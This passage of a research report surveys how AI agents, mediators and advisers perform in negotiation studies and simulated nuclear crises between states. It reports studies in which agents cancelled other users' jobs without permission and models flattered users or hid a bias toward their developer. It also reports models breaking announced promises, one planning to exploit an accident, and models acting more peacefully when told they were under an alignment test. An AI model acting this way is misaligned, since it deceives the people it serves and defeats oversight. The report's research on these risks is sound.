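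### One agent each, or one for everyone?

If each side has its own delegate, the delegates can fail to coordinate even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios where simulated users had to share something. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, patients with urgent problems needed appointments at a full clinic. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study.

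| What users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the separate agents.

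Most of the failures look like carelessness. When 16 users shared a computing budget, only 10% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 did anything, compared with 66% when four users shared one. In group orders and bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that made the final order, but it arrived before that agent acted in only 47–67% of cases. Some agents were more aggressive. Those running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did.

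The agents missed good outcomes because they didn't act, or acted before reading their messages. Neither failure fits Fearon's three causes, so AI delegates could add a new source of failure.

Simple rules helped a lot. When the software stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when nothing changed. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. Letting agents talk to each other helped less reliably. For four of the five models, agents in the clinic that could read shared notes but couldn't send messages did at least as well as agents that could send them.

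For states, the single agent corresponds to an AI intermediary and the separate agents to AI delegates, so these results seem to favour the intermediary. But the single agent could decide for everyone, and the simulated users told it honestly what they needed. Rival states would be unlikely to give an intermediary either advantage. If a government exaggerated its needs to get a larger share, the intermediary would face the problems of false reporting described earlier.

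### AI mediators

The best-known early test of AI mediation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom used it on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

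Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That was impressive for the time, but the groups only had to agree on a statement. Nobody had to give up anything or trust others to keep a promise, and nobody had much to gain by hiding an opinion.

Later tests use disputes in which the two sides want different things. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer, played by GPT-4o, who said he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had written about each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

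| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be luck. Disputes in the study failed 7 percentage points less often with the AI mediator than with no mediator, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 points less often to 11 points more often. The researchers would have needed roughly 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real 7-point difference.

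The AI mediator did calm the sellers down. On a scale from 0 to 1, their negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after, while human mediators had no clear effect. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges. The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had different priorities, these proposals may have helped them reach deals with a higher combined value than they did with human mediators, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

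Walking away cost sellers a bonus of up to $3, nearly as much as the $3.50 they received for taking part, but about half the disputes still ended that way. Fearon's theory leaves out anger and pride, so it would not explain many of these failures. AI mediators might do some good simply by keeping talks civil, even if they never learn either side's secrets.

The trial can't show whether AI mediators would overcome the problem of private information, because Hale and Gratch gave the mediators both sides' priorities at the start. Sellers chose their own priorities and earned bonuses based on them, so they had no reason to misreport them to the mediator, whereas a government would have strong reasons to.

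### Advice that flatters

Developers train language models partly on people's approval, which can teach the models to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Even mild flattery could be dangerous in a negotiation between states.

In this report's first example, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Suppose each side has an adviser whose estimate is wrong by only 11 percentage points. A's adviser tells A that its chance of winning is 0.71, and B's adviser tells B that A's chance is 0.49. A now wants at least 0.61, but B will concede at most 0.59, so no deal is possible.

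Negotiators may not notice when an AI adviser flatters them, because advice can feel useful without helping. Players in the chip game liked the adviser best even though it hardly improved their results. A government could check for flattery by giving its adviser the same facts twice, telling it once that the user is A and once that the user is B. If the estimate of A's chances falls from 0.71 to 0.49 when the user changes from A to B, the adviser is flattering at least one side.

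### When only one side has the help

One-sided help can shift value from one party to the other, as it did for ACE's students and for the executives, but it can also benefit both. When some players in the chip game used the AI delegate, players without help gained 21.6% more than before, according to Zhu and colleagues, because the delegate proposed trades that were good for both sides. The effect on the unaided side therefore depends partly on whether the AI seeks joint gains or a larger share for its user.

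Players in the chip game didn't know who was using AI. Diplomats would probably know, or at least suspect, that the other side was using it, and might become more guarded. Bahmani's (2026) doctoral dissertation examines how knowing that the other side has used AI affects negotiators' behaviour and results, and what part gender plays.

The United States and China both have strong models of their own, so the gap in access between them is smaller than the gap between either of them and most other countries. A smaller country that used an American company's model to prepare for talks with Washington would be sending its negotiating position to a company under American law. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead, but the best of these are some months behind the leading models and mostly Chinese.

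### From online games to foreign ministries

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI delegates to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan, but a company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract. Foreign ministries have been more cautious. The US State Department introduced an internal chatbot called StateChat in 2024, and staff use it mainly for office work such as translating, summarising and drafting. This could still affect negotiations, because a diplomat who reads only the summary of a cable may miss a hint that the other side is willing to change its position.

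None of the trials above recruited serving diplomats, and the 120 executives are the closest substitute. Diplomats are more experienced than people who sign up for online studies, so they may have less to learn from a coach. They also work in teams with lawyers and technical experts, who already do some of what an AI adviser would do. But talks about AI would cover many connected issues, and even experts can lose track of possible trades in such talks.

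Help with finding trades seems most likely to carry over to talks between states, because governments also have different priorities and miss good packages. Help with calming people down may carry over to the negotiators, but less so to the leaders who instruct them from outside the room.

The trials provide almost no evidence about commitment problems. In the chip game, the software carried out each trade as soon as both players accepted it, and in the jersey dispute, the researchers paid the bonus once the two sides agreed. Nobody could accept a deal, grow stronger and then demand better terms. An AI that raised the rate of agreement under these conditions might not help two states that already know which deal they want but don't trust each other to keep it.

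Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. People who stand to lose $3 might walk away out of spite, which leaders facing a nuclear war presumably wouldn't do. But leaders also have to defend a deal at home, which none of the participants had to do, so they might reject advice that an online player would have taken. They would also be much less willing to let an AI make the final move, which was the only kind of help that clearly raised scores in the chip game before the statistical correction.

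Researchers could build some of these conditions into a trial by having diplomats from two countries hold mock talks, with secret strengths that give them a reason to bluff and a later round in which either side can break the deal. They would struggle to find enough diplomats. With 40 pairs using AI and 40 without it, a trial would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in the share of talks that fail from 50% to about 20%.

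## How do AI models behave in simulated crises between states?

Researchers can put AI models through the same crisis thousands of times, even when they can't find enough diplomats for a trial. They give a language model a briefing and a list of actions, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike, and record what it chooses. In some studies the model advises a government by answering a single question. In others it plays a national leader against another model for many turns, which shows whether it escalates, does what it announced, judges its opponent correctly and reaches a settlement.

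### Early results

The best-known early system was CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy with people. In this board game, seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once, so nothing stops a player from breaking a promise. CICERO combined a language model with a separate program that planned its moves. Across 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and concluded that CICERO won through strategy but still had trouble with persuasion and deception. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 played Diplomacy worse when the rules allowed negotiation.

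In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the models chose from 27 actions. None of the models reduced tensions over the course of a game, and all tended to start arms races, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most.

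Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Changes to the scenario easily swayed the models, but describing the human players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions the models simulated for them. These results come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

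### What models advise governments to do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has worked with the company Scale AI to test models as advisers. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios, swapped different countries into them to make 66,473 questions, and put these to seven models in late 2024. When the choice was whether or not to use force, three of the seven recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern was much the same when all five countries faced identical scenarios. A model might therefore have given an American official more warlike advice than it gave a Chinese official about the same dispute.

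All seven models favoured agreements. They recommended joining, keeping or enforcing them more than 75% of the time for each of the five countries.

Newer models were less cooperative about nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each. China's GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate with arms control 72% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 56% of the time. But the models could answer only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". In a small rerun that added "none of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the apparent refusals may therefore have been objections to unconditional terms. That would be more hopeful for bargaining, since most serious arms treaties attach conditions.

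The answers also varied from run to run. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asks once can't tell whether the answer is typical, so a government should ask many times and look at how much the answers vary.

Advice from models can also differ from what people would do. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same exercises that groups of students had played, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. The second-round rate was hardly better than chance, since each menu had three to six options and random picks would have matched about 17–33% of the time.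 Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round.

### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne's simulation at King's College London is the most detailed study of models playing leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

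At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, though in two of those cases a simulated accident had escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action to that level. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but when there was a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of the games. The scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change. Still, a government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence by a certain date faces something like a deadline, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without one might give it much less cautious advice.

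No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The scoring partly explains this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Destruction mattered only if it weakened a side's forces or if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Otherwise, one side's gain was the other's loss, as if *c*, the cost of fighting in the bargaining model, were close to zero. With no cost there is no bargaining range, so no deal would have been better for both sides than fighting.

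### Do models reveal or conceal strength?

Payne's games provide more evidence about hidden intentions than about hidden strength, because each side received an estimate of the other's forces every turn. When little was at stake, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements. Once the crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, regardless of the level.

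GPT-5.2 gained an advantage in one game by appearing weak, because its restraint misled Gemini about what it would do under pressure. It held back for 18 turns and sometimes did less than it had threatened. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead launched several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

The accidents are also relevant to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have announced. When an accident made a model's action more extreme, only that model was told it was unintended. The model could have explained this in its public statement, but in several cases that Payne quotes, it planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident "provides a 'madman' window". If governments let AI delegates handle such a channel, they would need to check that the delegates report accidents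 honestly.

None of these crisis simulations shows whether a model would exaggerate its strength to get better terms. The house-sale experiment described earlier comes closer, but it did not test whether a model would claim a higher minimum price than its real one.

### Do models keep promises, and trust them?

AI models often break promises when nothing enforces them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models announce a move in six simple games and then choose their actual move. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most models did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The games lasted one round, so models could not be punished later for breaking their promises.

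Repetition did not solve the problem. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three models and ten rounds, found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90% of their broken promises in advance. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others did not, which gave some higher payoffs than others from the first round to the last. American and Chinese AI delegates might misunderstand each other in the same way, even if neither intended to deceive.

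*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports preliminary rates of broken promises in the board game Diplomacy, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. Good human players also break promises in the game, so these rates don't necessarily indicate poor play.

Communication may still help. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which each model could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, a player's possible results were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The table combines the results for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

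| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |

In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round, before either model could read the other's messages. The prospect of exchanging messages therefore seems to have prevented more wars than the messages themselves.

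The effect of a known ending fits the theory of repeated games. A player has no reason to hold back in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking. An AI race could have a similar effect if both governments expected it to end on a known date with one side in control.

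Chupilkin's games do not test the commitment problem that Powell described, because the models' relative power never changed. Payne's games come closer. In two of his scenarios, one state was rising and the other declining, and in every such game the models reasoned about acting before the opportunity passed. In one, Claude played the declining state and wrote that it had to act before its position worsened. This reasoning follows the logic of a preventive attack, but the prompts made it hard to avoid. According to the prompts, backing down would set off challenges to the declining state around the world, and Claude was assigned the role of aggressor. Neither side could offer a treaty for the other to accept or distrust.

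Using such models could make states' promises harder to believe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two states sign an arms agreement and then let their own models help make military decisions. Neither state could verify that the other's model would not escalate. The paper concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced under these conditions. That seems too strong, since inspectors can count missiles regardless of which models a state uses, but the concern is reasonable for agreements on how a state will behave in a crisis.

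### Can models divide a prize?

Most of these simulations give the models little opportunity to divide what is in dispute. Chupilkin's models could only attack or do nothing. One of Payne's scenarios concerned rare minerals, which two states could share, but its prompt included the line "there is no partial victory, winner takes all". The models' failure to split the minerals is therefore no evidence of whether they would accept a share.

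*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard, shows how hard it can be to build a deal in stages. Players made commitments two at a time and could not withdraw them. Everyone knew what everyone else wanted, and nobody had to fear broken promises, yet the players still missed good deals. The players were planning and learning algorithms, not language models, so the results don't show how well a current chatbot would do.

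The algorithms made larger errors when the players' interests conflicted and when more of the goals were all-or-nothing. Suppose a limit on AI training is worth having only if three countries all sign. The first to sign accepts a disadvantage and gains nothing until the third joins. An algorithm that considers only its immediate payoff will not sign first, while one that assumes the others will follow may sign a deal that never takes effect.

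No single method of judging a half-finished deal worked best in every game. In five games based on a climate negotiation exercise, the best method was to assume that others would carry out any credible harmful threat. This raised the players' total payoff by about 27 points compared with no negotiation. In a set of large invented games, considering only the immediate payoff worked best. Two systems that learned by trial and error left the players about 45 points worse off than without negotiation, though the margins of error were wide.

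None of these studies has two models with secret strengths bargain over a prize they can divide, and fight only if the talks fail. Researchers could fairly easily build such a test from the running example. In theory, state B will make the low offer and war will follow 30% of the time. With about 300 games with an AI intermediary and 300 without one, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate of war from 30% to 20%. In another version, they could raise A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first year, to see whether B's model attacks at once and whether shared technology or a penalty for cheating stops it.

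### How far to trust the results

Small changes to a prompt can change the outcome. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a 2026 simulation of a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and language about norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of a nuclear game. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The models might have treated a real request differently.

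Telling models that they are being tested can change their answers too. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success was the main consideration for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths were the main consideration for 12. The experiment told the models about the test, so it doesn't show how often they recognize one on their own. But it suggests that a model might look peaceful in a safety test and give more aggressive advice in use.

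The tested models also go out of date quickly. Chupilkin's 20 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Payne's three were much older, and none of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may be better at planning and finding trades, but they could also be better at deception.

Human war games share several of these faults. The organisers write the script, the players know that nobody will die, and few organisers can afford to repeat a game often. But the artificial setting does not fully explain the models' behaviour. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in 2018 that American officials and experts were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons in war games, even though those games had no real stakes either. Payne's scoring gave his models more reason to use them, so the comparison is rough.

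A government choosing an AI adviser can run simulations with the same model, instructions and documents it plans to use. This is a clear advantage over human war games, where players stand in for leaders who may act quite differently. The government would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

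## What research is under way to build bargaining tools for states?

Most of the AI models in these experiments were general-purpose systems built by companies. A few researchers and funders are developing AI specifically for bargaining, or studying how AI systems would bargain with each other, but hardly any of this work is intended for rival governments.

### Two agendas from 2020

Much of the current work goes back to two research agendas. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on the worst risks from advanced AI. Of Fearon's three explanations for war, Clifton kept private information and commitment problems. He set aside the third, indivisible stakes, because two countries could let a war simulator they both trusted decide who gets a disputed territory.

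One of Clifton's questions was whether openness makes dangerous commitments more or less likely. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a machine that would carry out a threat automatically. But the rival has little reason to build such a machine unless the country it is threatening can see it.

Allan Dafoe and colleagues published the other agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in December 2020. It covered cooperation among AI systems, among people and between the two, and included AI tools that help people cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues grouped the problems into four areas: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions.

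### Keeping options open for AI delegates

Two agendas cover most of CLR's current work. One studies how AI models develop harmful personas, and the other concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave neither side worse off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from April 2026, accepts that advanced AI systems would probably adopt such changes without help. But it warns that early systems, or the people running them, could rule out these changes by mistake, for example by locking AI delegates into incompatible demands.

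This agenda has three workstreams. The first tests whether current models recommend commitments of this kind or misunderstand the alternatives. The second is theoretical work on when each side would want to adopt a safe Pareto improvement, and it should also produce a case that CLR can put to AI companies. The third prepares AI systems to take over some of the research, which DiGiovanni says current models mostly do badly. CLR gives priority to mistakes that people could make soon and couldn't undo, and leaves less urgent questions about decision theory for future AI assistants.

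Researchers have not agreed on whether a scheme has to avoid raising an AI system's demands on a rival that stays out. For example, a system might demand 60% of a prize whether or not its rival joins the scheme, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the rival would stay out. The rival loses nothing by joining. However, the prospect of the scheme has raised the system's demand, so a clash is more likely if the rival does stay out.

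Work on bargaining has so far produced mostly theory, including the model of AI bargaining described earlier, and a guide to running the tests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's publications also include *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper from its personas agenda that is of more immediate use to governments. Jan Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of a user considering investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the bias. A government that used a foreign model as an analyst would want to check for similar biases.

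CLR is small. It set out to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget.

### Where the grants go

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, is one of the main funders in this area. In June 2026 it announced a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists four priorities: realistic test environments; the science of networks of AI agents; systems for identity, reputation and commitment between agents; and ways to oversee large numbers of agents.

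Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "AI-facilitated negotiation and mediation" from the fund. It gives three possible reasons for excluding a topic, but does not specify which applies here: the topic has other channels, concerns the safety of single agents, or falls outside the call's technical focus. However, the foundation treats the subject as a separate funding area. Its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites work on tools for negotiation and conflict resolution, and includes armed conflict among the problems important enough to qualify.

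The foundation's past grants had a similar focus to the new fund. Its lists of awards up to July 2025 contain 17 grants worth roughly $3.7 million. Only one, worth $213,707 (about 6% of the total), funds a planned test of AI help for working negotiators. It went to Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard, for a humanitarian crisis project that runs until 2027. Her team is using language models to extract the important facts from negotiators' case files, and other algorithms to work out which coalitions to build and in what order. The team will try the method on ordinary people in invented scenarios and then on teams of frontline negotiators.

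Two smaller grants, worth about $100,000 together, fund research on international security. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University is developing ways to measure how well AI systems could coerce people. Some of the same abilities are useful for cooperation, since what makes a threat credible may also make a promise credible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has studied how interactions between AI agents could threaten peace.

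Through its *Scaling Trust* programme, ARIA aims to let AI agents that represent different people make secure contracts without an intermediary. It planned to open an arena for testing such agents in the third quarter of 2026.

### Forethought's list of projects

Forethought has gone furthest in describing tools that rival states might use, though it mostly proposes projects for others to build. It ranks six technologies roughly by how achievable they are today. Help with group decisions comes first, followed by automated negotiation, which includes the confidential intermediary described earlier, and then cheap arbitration. Confidential monitoring of agreements, which the AI auditor described earlier would carry out, comes last.

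Most of the suggested first steps are modest. People could try using AI negotiators to agree on the temperature of their office. An arbitration firm could give an AI system the same evidence as its human arbitrators and compare the decisions. Developers could use the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to test software that checks public claims against internal records, since investigators already know what Enron's executives were hiding.

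Two of the proposals would be particularly useful to rival states. One is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or fake. An AI auditor would need this ability, because a state that wanted to cheat could give it a complete set of false records. The other is a tool that reads a draft treaty or constitution, predicts how the parties will behave under it and looks for loopholes. Either side could use this tool alone, before it trusted the other.

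Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses. Monitoring tools need large early investments and their benefits are widely shared, so Forethought doubts that the market will pay for them and wants governments and philanthropists to help.

### Tools for diplomats

Researchers at CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the two benchmarks in the previous section, have mainly studied how models would advise one government. Their results help an official choose a model, or decide not to trust one, but do not show whether two governments with AI advisers would reach more agreements.

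Harvard and the Geneva Graduate Institute helped organise an online forum for negotiators and researchers in January 2026. The AI Negotiation Forum's call for contributions, *Navigating Negotiation and Diplomacy in the Age of AI*, listed seven themes, including training, cultural differences, new AI systems and the danger that negotiators who rely on AI will lose their skills. None covered checking whether the parties keep an agreement.

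### Which causes get the attention

| Programme | Cause of failure it mainly addresses | Whom it serves | Trust needed between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR: safe Pareto improvements | clashing commitments by AI delegates | both sides | each must be able to verify the other's AI |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fund | commitment and coordination between AI agents | everyone whose agents interact | shared rules and infrastructure |
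| Forethought: negotiation | private information | both sides | a mediator both accept |
| Forethought: monitoring | commitment | both sides | an auditor or hardware both accept |
| CSIS | bad advice | one side | none |
| Harvard's humanitarian project | missed trades in complex talks | one side | none |
| AI Negotiation Forum | lack of skill | mostly one side | none |

The projects that need no trust between rivals are the easiest to start, and several have already produced results. They mostly address human or machine error, which Fearon's theory leaves out. Private information gets a fair amount of attention, at least in proposals. For shared uncertainty, Forethought hopes that AI forecasters with good track records could bring two sides' expectations closer together.

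Much less work addresses the commitment problem between governments. CLR and the 2026 fund study promises made by AI systems, but a president can overrule an AI system. Some of these programmes work on the verification that any deal would need, but none is otherwise testing how two states could get through a large shift in power. Almost no work addresses indivisible stakes. In Clifton's simulated war, as in a lottery, the loser may refuse to accept the result.

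### A trial of advisers and intermediaries

None of the trials described in this report compares private advisers with a shared intermediary when both sides have a reason to bluff and one will soon be able to break the deal, though such a trial would not be hard to run.

Suppose two strangers, A and B, have half an hour to agree on how to share $20, which the software will pay in two instalments of $10. Each has a secret card that shows what that player will get if the talks fail. A's card is equally likely to be worth $2 or $6, and B's is equally likely to be worth $12 or $16. If A has $6 and B has $16, they should walk away, because the cards are worth $22 together. In the other three cases, some deal would leave both better off, and the researchers would count a failure to agree as a missed deal.

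For half the pairs, the software pays both instalments as agreed. For the other half, power shifts after the first instalment. A can then demand new terms, and if B refuses, A gets $9 and B gets nothing. A therefore has no reason to settle for less than $9, so B can count on at most $11 from the whole deal, even if A lets B have all of the first instalment. Both of B's possible cards are worth more than that, so B should walk away at the start.

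The researchers would randomly give a third of the pairs no AI, a third a private adviser for each player, and a third a shared intermediary that hears from both in confidence. The advisers and the intermediary would run on the same model. The intermediary could follow this rule, which both players would know:

| A reports | B reports | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $12 | A gets $5, B gets $15 |
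| $6 | $12 | A gets $6.40, B gets $13.60 |
| $2 | $16 | A gets $3.60, B gets $16.40 |
| $6 | $16 | no deal |

If B is honest, an A with the $2 card gains an average of $2.30 over the card's value by telling the truth, and $2.20 by claiming to have $6. The same is true of a B with the $12 card. In theory, then, the intermediary could complete every worthwhile deal when power is stable. This is possible because each side's card has only two possible values. With many values, the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found could apply, so a later trial should include that harder case.

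When power is stable, a clear fall in missed deals would be evidence that the intermediary helps. No fall would suggest that players lied to it or rejected its proposals. Each player should play several games, each with a new partner, because people may be honest with an unfamiliar system and start to lie once they have worked out how it sets the terms. If the benefit disappeared by the fifth game, governments could expect little from the tool.

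Private advisers would pass if they reduced missed deals, even if each player's average share stayed the same. They would fail if both told their users to hold out and more talks collapsed. Adding a group in which only one player had an adviser would show whether the advice creates value or just moves it from one player to the other.

When power shifts, neither tool changes what A can do later, so theory predicts no improvement. If pairs with AI agreed more often, the researchers would need to check what A did next. If A kept its word, the AI might have built some trust that the theory leaves out. If A demanded new terms, the AI would have talked B into a bad deal, even though the drop in missed deals would look like a success. The researchers should therefore also report how much B ended up with.

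A further version could let A deposit $7 with the software and forfeit it if A demanded new terms. If B gets the whole first instalment, A could gain at most $6.40 by reopening any of the deals in the table, so the deposit would make A's promise to keep to the terms credible. If an AI adviser or intermediary led more pairs to use the deposit, that would show AI helping with a commitment problem, which no trial has done yet.

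If 40% of possible deals fail without AI, the researchers would need about 150 pairs with a possible deal in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25%. A quarter of pairs have no possible deal, so each group would need about 200 pairs. The six main groups would take 1,200 pairs and about $24,000 in prizes if each pair played once. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* puts the median grant at nearly £150,000, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. A good result would justify a smaller trial with diplomats.

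### Should anyone hurry?

Supporters of early work argue that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that when AI is improving quickly, even a small speed-up could bring a protective tool into use before the danger it addresses. If a dangerous AI capability were 24 months away and a reliable treaty monitor 27, speeding up the monitor by four months would make it arrive first. Governments would also need time to trust the tool, which is a reason to start with low-stakes uses well before a crisis.

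People who favour this work disagree about how many people should do it. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, of which negotiation tools are only one kind. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that something like a few hundred people work in the field for now, because it is immature and could do harm.

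Some supporters of these tools also fear collusion. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. It calls its proposals "defence-favoured" because it wants people to choose versions that protect more than they endanger, rather than speed up coordination tools in general. Its examples of tools with little potential for misuse are open facilitation of group decisions and widely available tools for analysing rules. But rivals that hide their strength need confidentiality, so the tools that would help them most are among the riskier ones. Two governments could also use a secret intermediary to make a deal at the expense of everyone else.

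Better coordination within groups might not bring peace between them. A commenter on *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory*, a forum post in favour of such tools, asked what would stop the tools from producing a few well-organised factions in conflict with each other. Unequal access could make this worse, because a state with a much better adviser than its rival might push for more and leave the rival less willing to talk. And if AI systems handled negotiation, arbitration and monitoring, anyone who hacked them, or a system with harmful aims of its own, could influence all three.

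Most of these tools raise less concern about speeding up the AI race. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that automated negotiation is peripheral to AI progress. It might speed up that progress by attracting investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. This argument seems right for an AI intermediary, but it is less convincing for AI analysts, whose forecasts could make a close race more reckless or prompt an attack. It is also less convincing for tools that make commitments binding, which Forethought itself warns could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

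Critics also ask why anyone should do this research now, when more capable AI could do it later. This is a good objection to polishing tools that the next model will make obsolete. It applies less to running trials with people, agreeing on rules for handling secrets, or getting two governments to accept the same auditor, because these take time however good the AI is.

Companies already have a reason to build private advisers, which one side can buy and use against the other, but much less reason to build auditors and intermediaries for governments that distrust each other. Public and charitable money would therefore probably do more good if spent on these shared tools, starting with versions whose rules anyone can inspect.
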